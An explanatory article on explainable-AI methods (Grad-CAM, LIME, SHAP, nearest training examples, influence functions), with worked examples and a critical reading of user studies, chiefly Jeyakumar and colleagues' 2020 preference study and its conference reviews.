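# User studies comparing saliency maps and LIME with nearest training examples

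## How a heatmap, a local surrogate and a nearest training example explain a prediction

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to give people reasons for a model's outputs. These reasons are needed most for neural networks. A network learns from a training set (a large collection of labelled cases) by adjusting a great many internal numbers. It can then label a photograph, a recording or a sentence, but it gives no readable account of how it reached the label. Some explanation methods mark the parts of the input that mattered. Others build a simple model that approximates the network's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained, and others retrieve the training cases that the network treats as most similar to that input.

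In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues let lay people choose between such explanations, and the participants preferred the training examples for images, audio and heart signals. This preference alone doesn't show that people understood the network better through examples, or that examples describe the network more accurately. To see why, one has to know what each method computes.

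### One photograph and one label

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave Google's Inception network a photograph of a dog and an acoustic guitar. The network assigned a probability of 0.32 to "electric guitar", 0.24 to "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 to "Labrador". The top label was wrong but plausible, and a viewer might reasonably ask why the network ranked it first.

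A saliency map is an image laid over the photograph that marks the regions that most affected the output. A colour version is called a heatmap, and here its warm colours would probably fall somewhere on the guitar. Ribeiro and colleagues used their own method, LIME, which shows a few important patches of the photograph and greys out the rest. For "electric guitar", the important patch was the fretboard, which looks much the same on acoustic and electric guitars. An explanation by nearest training examples would leave the photograph unchanged and show a few labelled training images beside it, presumably of other guitars in similar positions.

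### Grad-CAM: weighting the last feature maps

Most of these networks are convolutional. They slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Early layers respond to edges and blotches. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to things like object parts and its feature maps still preserve roughly where those parts are, which later layers do not.

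Let $y^c$ be the network's raw score for class $c$, before the final softmax step turns scores into probabilities, and let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that last layer. Grad-CAM then works as follows.

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps and the score.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every map, that is, how fast $y^c$ would rise if that cell's value rose a little.
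3. Average the gradients over each map's $Z$ cells. The average is the map's weight:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

4. Add up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replace negative values with zero (an operation called ReLU):

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image in colour.

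A toy network with only two feature maps, each 2 by 2, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the first responds to strings and frets and the second to fur, and that the class is "electric guitar":

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.6&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.2&-0.6\\-0.4&-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

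The gradients average to 0.5 for the first map and −0.5 for the second. The weighted sum and its ReLU are

$$0.5\,A^1-0.5\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1.5\\0.5&-1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The enlarged heatmap shows a strong patch at the top left, a faint one below it, and nothing on the right. Fur on the right counted against "electric guitar", but the ReLU leaves that side blank, so a viewer cannot tell evidence against a label from no evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU on purpose because negative cells probably belong to other classes, and without it their maps sometimes spread beyond the object in question.

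Real grids are larger than 2 by 2 but still coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues give 14 by 14 cells for VGG, a standard image network. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network whose last layer has 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. The finished heatmap looks smooth because its colours are interpolated between those cells, which adds no detail.

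The map depends on which class one asks about. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, the map for each animal covers that animal, but it does not show what within the region led to the prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues give the example of the label "tiger cat". Grad-CAM finds the cat easily, but its blurry map does not show why the network chose that variety of cat. They therefore propose Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged map by a much finer pixel-level map to bring out the stripes and pointed ears. With the ordinary heatmap, viewers have to guess the reason. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) warn in *Explainable Deep Learning* that these guesses are especially likely to differ when people do not know what method produced the picture.

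Jeyakumar and colleagues used Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, because its heatmaps are more compact. They also tested the plain gradient map, which colours each pixel by the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel.

### LIME: a simple model fitted to altered copies

Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals, whereas LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works on any classifier because it needs only the outputs. LIME produces a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the classifier near a single input.

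To explain a prediction for an image, LIME first divides the image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. It then makes altered copies by greying out superpixels at random, runs each copy through the classifier, and records the probability of the class of interest. It fits a linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The model gives each superpixel one number, its contribution to the output when visible. For text, the units are words, and the altered copies leave some words out.

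Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is a candidate simple model from a family $G$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. In their version $\Omega$ is infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ superpixels and zero otherwise. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted squared error over the altered copies:

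$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which superpixels it keeps, $D$ is a distance from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. Finding the best $K$ superpixels exactly takes too much computation, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a regression technique that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

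Suppose the guitar photograph has just three superpixels: fretboard, guitar body and dog. The outputs below are invented, except for the 0.32. $D$ is the number of greyed superpixels, and $\sigma$ is set so that greying one halves the weight, which means greying two cuts it to a sixteenth.

| Fretboard | Body | Dog | Output for "electric guitar" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | visible | 0.32 | 1 |
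| grey | visible | visible | 0.06 | 1/2 |
| visible | grey | visible | 0.24 | 1/2 |
| visible | visible | grey | 0.34 | 1/2 |
| visible | grey | grey | 0.10 | 1/16 |

The weighted fit gives coefficients of 0.247 for the fretboard, 0.086 for the body and −0.014 for the dog. With $K=2$, Lasso drops the dog, and refitting gives 0.241 for the fretboard and 0.079 for the body. The viewer sees the guitar with the dog greyed out.

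In the last row, the classifier returns only 0.10 for the fretboard by itself, whereas the surrogate with all three superpixels gives 0.247. The error has little effect on LIME's fit because that copy is far from the original photograph and so has little weight. If all five rows counted equally, the coefficients would be 0.193, 0.107 and 0.007, and the dog would change from slight evidence against "electric guitar" to slight evidence for it. The width $\sigma$, which viewers don't see, can therefore decide the sign of a weak contribution.

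A surrogate is reliable only near its input. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that matter locally need not matter to the model as a whole, and vice versa. They add that a linear model may fail even locally if the classifier is highly nonlinear there, and that superpixels cannot explain some behaviour. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch is responsible. Jeyakumar and colleagues also got different explanations from repeated runs on the same input because the sampling is random.

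Like a heatmap, LIME can show which region of an image mattered but not what in that region mattered. This is less of a problem when the region contains little besides one thing, such as snow. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing any explanation, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible feature; after seeing the LIME pictures, 25 did. But a patch of fretboard contains strings, frets, wood grain and a characteristic long shape, and the greyed-out picture does not show which of these mattered.

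The user studies also compare LIME with SHAP and Anchor. SHAP divides the model's output among the input's features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Anchor searches for an if-then rule about the input under which the classifier's prediction stays the same with high probability.

### Nearest training examples: comparing activations

An explanation by nearest training examples compares images by their activations in the network. The new image and every training image are run through the network, and each image's activations at a late layer are stored as a vector (a long list of numbers). The explanation consists of the training images whose vectors are closest to the new image's. Comparing raw pixels would be simpler, but the ranking would be the same for every network, so it could not explain a particular network's prediction.

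"Closest" has more than one meaning. Jeyakumar and colleagues used cosine similarity at the last convolutional layer, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_ib_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, also used the last convolutional layer but measured L2 (straight-line) distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2}$.

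Cosine similarity and L2 distance can retrieve different nearest training examples. Suppose a new image has the activations (3, 4) and the training set contains images with activations (6, 8) and (4, 3). Cosine similarity retrieves (6, 8), which has the same mixture of features at double the strength. It points in the same direction as (3, 4), so its similarity is 50/(5 × 10) = 1, compared with 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96 for (4, 3). L2 distance retrieves (4, 3), which has a slightly different mixture at a similar strength, because it is about 1.41 away, compared with 5 for (6, 8). Neither result is inherently correct, but the choice of measure changes which photograph a study participant would see.

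When all vectors have the same length, L2 distance, cosine similarity and dot product give the same ranking, because the squared L2 distance equals $\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2-2\,a\cdot b$ and only $a\cdot b$ can vary. When lengths differ, the dot product is a poor choice because a few very long vectors can have the largest dot product with almost any input. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, measured how often the top training example belonged to the class the model had predicted, using image, text and table data. With activations from the last hidden layer, the average was 0.89 for cosine similarity, 0.88 for L2 distance and 0.58 for the dot product. The cosine between gradients of the training loss scored highest, at 0.996, but the two user studies did not use it.

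On these figures, the choice between cosine and L2 distance matters little on average. Which examples are searched probably matters more. Jeyakumar and colleagues define the search over the whole training set, so a neighbour from another class can appear and suggest that the prediction may be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues showed only the three nearest images from the predicted class. The model wrongly classified one of their test images as a lorikeet, a kind of parrot, and the explanation still consisted of three lorikeets because the search excluded other classes. A viewer can then doubt the label only by noticing that the birds do not match. But the restriction may also prevent confusion, since Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that a similar example for which the model predicts something else can confuse a user it was supposed to reassure.

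A nearest training example doesn't show why the model considers it similar to the input. Poché and colleagues observe that if two objects are both red and round, a person may think the colour matters when the model relies on the shape. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) found cases of this in a bird classifier. The network scored a patch from a spotted catbird as very similar to a patch from another species. The researchers altered one property of the test image at a time and measured how far the similarity score fell. The match depended on the dotted texture, contrast and shape, and hue was unimportant, although a person looking at the catbird might have searched for something green.

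Showing more than one match helps somewhat. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *This Looks Like Those* that several patches make it easier to see what they have in common, such as a shade of blue. That works if the patches differ in everything else. Three photographs of a green parrot on a branch share the green, the parrot and the branch, so they don't show which of these the model matched. The nearest example may also be far from the input, with nothing in the display to reveal it.

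### Other explanations that use examples

Explanation by example includes more than nearest training examples, and studies that pool its different types compare different things. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, sorts examples by their features and the model's prediction for them. Similar examples share features with the input but not necessarily its prediction, typical examples share its prediction but not necessarily its features, and counterfactual examples have similar features but a different prediction.

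Prototypes are a small set of typical examples that represent a class or the whole dataset, usually chosen in advance rather than for a particular input. Some networks use prototypes to classify. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such network, ProtoPNet, which learns a set of prototypical image parts, measures how strongly each occurs in a new image, and adds up the similarities to reach a label. Its displays look much like nearest neighbours with a heatmap on top, but ProtoPNet makes its prediction by comparing the image with prototypes, whereas nearest training examples are retrieved after an ordinary network has made its prediction without using them.

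A counterfactual changes the outcome. When it has to come from the training set, it is the closest case that the model $h$ labels differently:

$$\mathrm{CF}(x)=\arg\min_{x'\in X_{\text{train}},\;h(x')\neq h(x)}\mathrm{dist}(x,x')$$

For the guitar photograph, a counterfactual might be a very similar picture that the network labels "acoustic guitar", from which the viewer learns something about where the boundary between the two labels lies. Many counterfactual methods generate an artificial image rather than use a real one. An artificial image can be closer to the input but may not look real. Poché and colleagues also describe the semi-factual, a case as far from the input as possible that still gets the same label.

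Influence functions pick training cases by their effect on what the model learned. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from the question of how a prediction would change if one training case were missing. Retraining the network once per case would take far too long, so they estimate the effect of giving training case $z$ slightly more weight:

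$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

$L$ is the loss, the error that training reduces, $\hat\theta$ are the trained parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing $z$ from the $n$ training cases changes the test loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains that, after influences are converted to scores, a positive score means that removing the training case would lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score means that removing it would raise that confidence.

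Influential training examples can look nothing like the input. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten ones from sevens and found a training seven that made the model less sure that a test seven was a seven, because the two were written so differently. A nearest-neighbour search would miss such an example because it measures similarity and ignores what happened during training.

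### What the studies measure

User studies put these explanations in front of people and record one of four things.

Preference is the simplest measure. Jeyakumar and colleagues showed participants an input, the predicted label and two explanations drawn at random from those available, and asked which was better. A method's preference rate is the share of its comparisons in which participants chose it. Every comparison has one winner, so if all pairs appear equally often, the rates average 50%, however good or bad the explanations are. A high rate means that participants usually preferred the method to the others in that study.

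To measure self-rated understanding, researchers ask participants how well they think they understand the model, typically on a numbered scale. This works for a single explanation, without another to compare it with. There is still no correct answer to score the rating against, so a participant who confidently misreads an explanation will give a high rating.

In forward simulation, the participant predicts the model's output on an input, and the researcher compares this prediction with the model's actual output. This is close to what Nauta and colleagues call simulatability, where a user works out the model's prediction from the input and the explanation. The model's mistakes must be predicted too.

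Human-AI team accuracy is how often a person who sees the model's prediction, with or without an explanation, makes the right decision. Nguyen and colleagues showed each participant an image, the predicted label and the network's confidence. Some groups also saw a heatmap or three nearest training images. Participants then judged whether the predicted label was correct, and the researchers scored their answers against the image's true label.

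These last two measures have different correct answers for the guitar photograph. In forward simulation, participants should answer "electric guitar", because the network predicted that label. For team accuracy, they should recognize that the prediction is wrong, which anyone who knows guitars can do without learning anything about the network.

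## The 2020 study in which people preferred training examples

Jeyakumar and colleagues asked participants to pick the better of two explanations of the same prediction. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and had 4,970 answers from 455 people after discarding careless responses. When nearest training examples were one of the two explanations, participants chose them 89.6% of the time for images, 84.8% for heartbeats and 70.9% for audio. For text, participants chose them only 43.7% of the time, and LIME had the highest rate at 70.4%.

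### What the participants saw

The researchers set four tasks, trained a convolutional network for each, and ran a separate questionnaire for each.

| Task | Dataset | Classes | Network's F1 score | Questions per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.8% | 15 |
| Text | Sentiment140 | 2 | 83.5% | 12 |
| Audio | Speech Commands | 10 | 90.2% | 6 |
| Heartbeats | MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | 5 | 86.2% | 12 |

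The F1 score combines how often a classifier is right when it assigns a label with how many of that label's true cases it finds. The researchers drew the test inputs at random, so with scores this high, most of the predictions participants saw were probably correct. The published rates don't separate correct predictions from wrong ones, so they mostly describe which explanations people prefer when the network is right.

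The CIFAR-10 photographs show things like ships and airplanes and are only 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers chose Sentiment140, a set of positive and negative tweets, because short texts would keep participants engaged. The audio clips are one-second recordings of spoken keywords, and the heartbeats come from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. The researchers left out tables of data because people usually use linear models or decision trees for those, and these models are readable without a separate explanation.

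One of the paper's illustrations uses a tweet about cooking with a stepfather, which the network labelled positive. Anchor's explanation was the single word "with". The nearest training examples were three other tweets, about jogging with a mother, shopping with a best friend, and a glee club party.

The image questionnaire included all six methods: Grad-CAM++, the plain gradient map (which the paper calls "saliency maps"), LIME, SHAP, Anchor and nearest training examples. The other questionnaires had four methods each. The text questionnaire left out Grad-CAM++ and the gradient map, and the audio and heartbeat questionnaires left out LIME and Anchor. The researchers omitted these methods because they would have been difficult to adapt, and they didn't want to show a method at its worst.

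The researchers adapted SHAP, the gradient map and Grad-CAM++ to audio and heartbeats. For Grad-CAM++ and the gradient map, they treated each signal as an image with a single row, then coloured the background of the plotted signal at the times that mattered. For audio, they made videos in which a vertical bar moved across the waveform while the recording played. Nearest training examples needed no adaptation, since the explanation of a heartbeat was other heartbeats. On these two tasks, participants therefore preferred the examples to three methods adapted from other kinds of data, and the study did not compare the examples with LIME.

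The researchers also had to choose settings for most methods, partly by looking at the results. They tried different ways of approximating SHAP and kept those that seemed to give the best explanations for each kind of data. LIME and Anchor needed more tuning, including a choice among several algorithms for dividing a photograph into superpixels. Other researchers might have chosen different settings, and participants would then have seen different explanations from the same method.

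Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues found no ready-made software for retrieving the examples, so they wrote and released a library, ExMatchina. It takes a trained model, a set of candidate examples (normally the training data) and the name of one layer. Given a new input, it returns the candidates with the most similar activations at that layer, along with their positions in the dataset. The researchers recommend using the layer immediately after the last convolution, such as one that flattens the feature maps into a vector.

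Flattening a feature map preserves the location of each feature. For example, if a 2 by 2 feature map is 1 where a ship's hull appears and 0 elsewhere, a photograph with the hull at the top left gives the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), and one with the same hull at the bottom right gives (0, 0, 0, 1). The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0, although both photographs contain the same hull. The search therefore tends to favour photographs with the object in the same place. Jeyakumar and colleagues observed that the nearest images commonly matched the input in position, orientation and relative size.

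ExMatchina also has to show people training data, so with medical records, explaining a result for one patient's heartbeat means showing another patient's. The researchers warn about this privacy risk and suggest ways to anonymise the examples, but they did not test how much this would harm the explanations.

The researchers paid participants 15 dollars an hour and used two filters to remove careless ones. The first removed anyone who finished faster than a person could quickly read the questionnaire. The second removed anyone who failed 20% of the validation questions, which accompanied each input. For images, text and audio, participants had to say whether they agreed with the network's label, without seeing the true one. The researchers didn't expect lay people to know the right label for heartbeats, so there they supplied it and asked whether the network was correct. Participants could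 therefore answer by comparing the two labels, without looking at the ECG.

### Reading the preference rates

In the table below, the figure for images means that examples won 89.6% of the comparisons that included them, not that 89.6% of people preferred examples.

| Method | Images | Heartbeats | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training examples | 89.6 ± 2.6% | 84.8 ± 2.5% | 70.9 ± 4.7% | 43.7 ± 3.9% |
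| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 ± 4.5% | 42.0 ± 3.5% | 48.1 ± 5.3% | – |
| LIME | 47.7 ± 4.5% | – | – | 70.4 ± 3.6% |
| Gradient map | 39.4 ± 4.3% | 40.4 ± 3.5% | 46.1 ± 5.1% | – |
| Anchor | 38.9 ± 4.3% | – | – | 25.8 ± 3.5% |
| SHAP | 33.7 ± 4.3% | 32.8 ± 3.3% | 34.7 ± 4.8% | 59.9 ± 3.8% |

The figures after the ± signs give 95% confidence intervals, which the researchers calculated by bootstrapping, or resampling the answers many times to see how much the rate varied. On images, the intervals for Grad-CAM++ and LIME share about two-thirds of their length, so the study gives little reason to rank one above the other. The same is true of Grad-CAM++ and the gradient map on audio and heartbeats. The examples lead on all three tasks by far more than this kind of sampling error can explain.

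These intervals are probably a little too narrow. For a rate $p$ based on $n$ independent answers, the interval is about $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The published widths therefore imply roughly 1,470 comparisons for images, 1,240 for text, 720 for audio and 1,540 for heartbeats. These add up to 4,970, the number of answers in the study, which suggests that the researchers treated every answer as independent. But each person answered several questions, and somebody who prefers examples once will probably prefer them again.

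A harsh correction counts each person only once. At 15 questions each, about 98 people made the 1,470 image comparisons, so the interval for the examples widens from ±2.6 to about ±6 points, but the examples are still far ahead. The correction matters more on text, where LIME's interval (70.4 ± 8.8%) would overlap with SHAP's (59.9 ± 9.5%).

#### Why the rates average 50%

Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons between methods $i$ and $j$ that $i$ wins. With $k$ methods and equal pairing, the preference rate of method $i$ is its average over the $k-1$ rivals:

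$$r_i=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}$$

Each pair contributes 1 to the total, because $p_{ij}+p_{ji}=1$, and there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. The rates therefore add up to $k/2$ and average one half. The six image rates add up to 300.1%, or an average of 50% apart from rounding. The number of questions is also consistent with equal pairing. Six methods form 15 pairs and four methods form 6, so each participant could have seen every pair once or twice.

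A method's rate therefore depends on which methods it is compared with. Suppose a study compares only a heatmap with LIME, and participants choose the heatmap 60% of the time. The researchers then add nearest training examples, which participants choose over the heatmap 90% of the time. The heatmap's rate falls to (60 + 10)/2 = 35%, even though participants still choose it over LIME 60% of the time.

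Something similar happened to Grad-CAM++ on images. Its 50.8% looks like indifference, but one of its five rivals was the examples, which won nearly every comparison. The published table doesn't give the result for each pair, so its rate against the other four methods has to be estimated. The examples lost 10.4% of their comparisons on average. If Grad-CAM++ beat them exactly that often, its rate against the gradient map, LIME, SHAP and Anchor was

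$$\frac{5\times 50.8-10.4}{4}\approx 61\%$$

This figure is calculated from the published averages, and Jeyakumar and colleagues do not report it. It doesn't depend much on the assumption. If Grad-CAM++ did somewhat better against the examples, winning 15% of the time, the figure would be 60%. It could range from 50.5%, if Grad-CAM++ was the only method that ever beat the examples, to 63.5%, if it never beat them. The same assumption gives LIME about 57%. So people who saw no training examples would probably have chosen Grad-CAM++ or LIME more often than the other three methods, and a study without examples could easily have reported that lay people like heatmaps.

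It would have been reporting on Grad-CAM++, however. The researchers never tested ordinary Grad-CAM, and its larger, less compact heatmaps may have scored differently.

The examples' published win rate of 43.7% on text includes comparisons with Anchor, which lost 74.2% of its text comparisons on average. If the examples beat Anchor that often, they won only about 28% of their comparisons with LIME and SHAP. Part of the difference between LIME's win rates of 47.7% on images and 70.4% on text also comes from its rivals, rather than from people liking LIME more for text, because on images it had to compete with examples that almost always won.

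### What "better" could mean

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper by Jeyakumar and colleagues, published its four reviews. One reviewer asked whether the paper defined "better" anywhere. The reviewer argued that interpreting a participant's answer would require knowing what the participant thought the explanation meant.

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 user studies and sorted them by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability, or how well people and AI performed together. A participant in the 2020 study could have had any of these in mind when stating a preference. Two people could have given the same answer, one because the explanation made the label more believable and the other because it took less effort to read.

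In the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations improved self-rated understanding but had mixed effects on objective tests such as forward simulation. A choice between two explanations measures understanding even less directly than self-ratings do, since a participant can prefer one without claiming that either helped them understand the network.

Another reviewer of Jeyakumar and colleagues' paper thought the question was meaningful, but that it measured "which explanation approach provides explanations humans agree with the most, on average" rather than explanation quality. An explanation could lose because it correctly showed the network relying on something odd. The reviewer also suspected that the way ExMatchina retrieves examples gave it an unfair advantage.

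This reviewer proposed a different task, in which participants use the explanation to guess whether the model classified the input correctly, and a control group guesses without an explanation. Each answer could then be marked right or wrong, and the control group would show whether the explanations helped. Jeyakumar and colleagues had no control group. They asked whether the network's label was right in their validation questions, but they used the answers to remove participants and did not compare them across methods.

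### Who judged, and under what conditions

Two reviewers objected to lay people judging explanations of heartbeats. Jeyakumar and colleagues had chosen ECGs because the average person finds them relatively familiar, but someone can recognise an ECG without being able to tell one arrhythmia from another. The researchers conceded this by supplying the true label in the validation questions. Without medical knowledge, a participant can see that two traces look alike but can't judge whether the likeness matters for the diagnosis. The 84.8% for heartbeats is therefore weaker evidence than the 89.6% for images, where everyone can recognise a ship.

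Asking lay people can still be useful. The paper opens with a radiology diagnosis and names both the patient and the medical professional as people who need an explanation. If a hospital wants to know what patients would like to see, patients are the right people to ask, and most of them can't read an ECG either. But their answers are weak evidence of what a cardiologist would find useful.

A third reviewer complained that the paper didn't report the participants' ages or occupations, so the sample could represent only one section of the public. This is a fair objection to calling the results the preferences of the average end user. Mechanical Turk workers do online tasks for money and may be more comfortable with computers than most people. Still, a different mix of lay people seems unlikely to reverse a nine-to-one preference on simple photographs.

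The participants also had no practice. The reviewer who had asked about "better" would have added a learning period to familiarise them with the task and with what each method's output looks like, though not necessarily with how the methods work. The lack of practice probably hurt some methods more than others, because people can look at three photographs of ships without instruction but need some idea of what the colour stands for when they see a coloured patch on a waveform. The rates are best read as first impressions, which a week of use may or may not have changed.

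The results may also depend on how the explanations were displayed. One reviewer asked whether SHAP would have scored higher with a sharper overlay, or the heatmaps with different or fewer colours, and suggested testing several displays of each method. SHAP came last on images, audio and heartbeats but second on text, where whole words replace tiny coloured regions. That pattern fits the reviewer's suspicion without proving it, since SHAP was also compared with different methods on text. The size of the photographs could matter too, because at 32 by 32 pixels they have little detail for a heatmap to pick out. Another reviewer wanted the image study to include ImageNet, a standard collection of larger and more varied photographs, and CIFAR-100, which has more classes. For images, Jeyakumar and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10, so the 89.6% may not carry over to tasks like telling two similar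 birds apart.

Two other objections matter less. The reviewer who raised the display problem also considered 5,000 comparisons too few and had expected orders of magnitude more. More comparisons would narrow the intervals, which are already small compared with the examples' lead on images and heartbeats, but would not fix the undefined question or the unfamiliar display. Another reviewer worried that the validation questions for heartbeats measured the network's accuracy instead of the value of the explanation. They did, which weakens the filter but does not affect the preference rates, because those came from a separate question.

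The reviewers' final opinions differed. One kept a borderline accept rating because the field had no agreed way to evaluate explanations and a user study could complement the existing measures. The reviewer who had proposed the control group still found the takeaways "possibly misleading" after reading the researchers' reply, and thought that only a redesigned study could answer the concerns. The meta-review of Jeyakumar and colleagues' paper, which summarises the conference's decision, recommended acceptance because three of the four reviewers found the study interesting enough even as a first step.

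Jeyakumar and colleagues write that their results show which methods appeal most to people who may know nothing about machine learning, not that any method is inherently superior. This reading is reasonable, and it answers much of the criticism, because a study of appeal doesn't need a correct answer. But it is narrower than the aim stated in the paper's abstract, which is to find out which methods "are better in explaining model decisions".

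Later work has sometimes read the study more broadly. Poché and colleagues cite it, together with another study, for the claim that similar examples are "generally more convincing" to users than other approaches. But Jeyakumar and colleagues didn't ask whether the explanations convinced participants, and on text their participants preferred LIME. A convincing explanation would also need testing on the network's mistakes, because people who are convinced by it in those cases make the wrong decision.

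## Why people chose the examples, and whether the examples describe the model

Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest several reasons why participants preferred nearest training examples. They based these on looking through the explanations, and they report no reasons from the participants themselves. One reviewer of the paper called this part "hypothetical interpretation" and urged them to verify some of it with further studies. Later research is relevant to some of these reasons, but no study has tested them all together.

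### Maps that mark the sky

Jeyakumar and colleagues think some explanations lost votes because they contradicted what people expected. For a photograph of an aeroplane in the sky, a saliency map might mark the sky, while most people would name the aeroplane as the reason for the label. They report that maps for audio sometimes marked silence or background noise, and maps for heartbeats could mark the flat stretches between the spikes. LIME and Anchor occasionally hid parts of a photograph that people consider essential.

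Maps that missed the object probably lost some votes for that reason, but the researchers do not say how common they were. If the maps missed the object on a fifth of the photographs and the examples won all of those comparisons, the examples would still have had to win 87% of the others to reach their overall rate of 89.6%. Such maps can therefore explain most of the preference only if they were very common. The researchers released the participants' answers, so someone could sort the image questions by where the map fell and compare the results.

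### Examples that look like confirmation

The nearest training images usually showed the predicted class. For audio and heartbeats, Jeyakumar and colleagues found the matches "often impressively similar", down to the noise in the signal, the length of the event and its position in the recording. The network that produced the label also supplied the activations used to pick the examples, so three labelled ships beside a photograph of a ship are not independent support for the label "ship", even though they look like it. If the network represents the photograph badly, the label and the examples can both be wrong in the same way.

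The text results are the best evidence for this cause. The nearest tweets could seem unrelated to the input, and the examples lost their lead on text. But text also helped LIME, which could mark whole words, and this may also explain the result. The audio results fit less well, because the examples' lead was smaller on audio than on heartbeats even though the researchers praise both sets of matches equally. Participants may have found it harder to judge how similar two recordings were than to compare two plotted heartbeats.

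The conference reviewer suspected that the examples had an unfair advantage because the search for neighbours uses the network's activations. If the saliency map for an aeroplane marks the sky, the network presumably relied on the sky, and the search may retrieve images partly because their skies match. The viewer, however, sees more aeroplanes and approves of the examples. The reviewer asked whether the sky was also the most important region in the retrieved images, but the published paper doesn't report such a check.

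The objection is a good one because Jeyakumar and colleagues used the activations after the last convolutional layer for both Grad-CAM++ and the nearest examples. In the noisy recordings, if the network responds to background hiss, a heatmap that marks the hiss looks mistaken, but a training example with the same hiss looks like an especially good match. This is fair in a study of what people like, since people would see the examples this way, but it is a serious problem if the vote is supposed to show which method explains the network better.

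### Coarse maps, superpixels and unlabelled regions

People may have passed over some maps because they were hard to read. For a photograph 32 pixels wide, a network that halves the grid three times before its last convolutional layer has 4 by 4 cells in that layer, each covering 8 by 8 pixels. A heatmap that coarse can blur a ship into the water around it. But the gradient map, which has a value for every pixel, had a lower preference rate than Grad-CAM++, so coarseness alone can't be the reason.

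Jeyakumar and colleagues think LIME did poorly on images partly because it relies on superpixels. A badly placed boundary can make a reasonable explanation look wrong, a problem that doesn't arise with text. LIME's instability probably doesn't explain the poor result. Changes between repeated runs matter to an engineer, but participants who saw only one run could not notice them. LIME was also unstable on text, where it did best, while the stable gradient map and SHAP did badly on images.

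*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) reports what users said about similar displays. The researchers showed mock-up explanations of a bird classifier to 24 people, half of whom knew little about machine learning. All 24 had academic or research affiliations, so they were not typical of the public. The heatmaps coloured the important regions, the concept explanations were bar charts of bird parts, and the prototype explanations showed important image patches. Each type came in a static version and three interactive ones, and participants had to name the most and least important parts of the bird.

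The static concept charts confused 16 of the 24 participants. The charts crossed out any concept missing from the photograph, and one participant understood what this meant only after changing the colour of a bird part and watching the bars move. With prototypes, another participant liked a version that sorted the patches because it gave "a ranking of the similarity scores that I don't need to think about myself". For heatmaps, Panigrahi and colleagues mostly cite earlier studies, in which users complained that the intermediate colours were distracting and that they could not tell what object a marked region contained.

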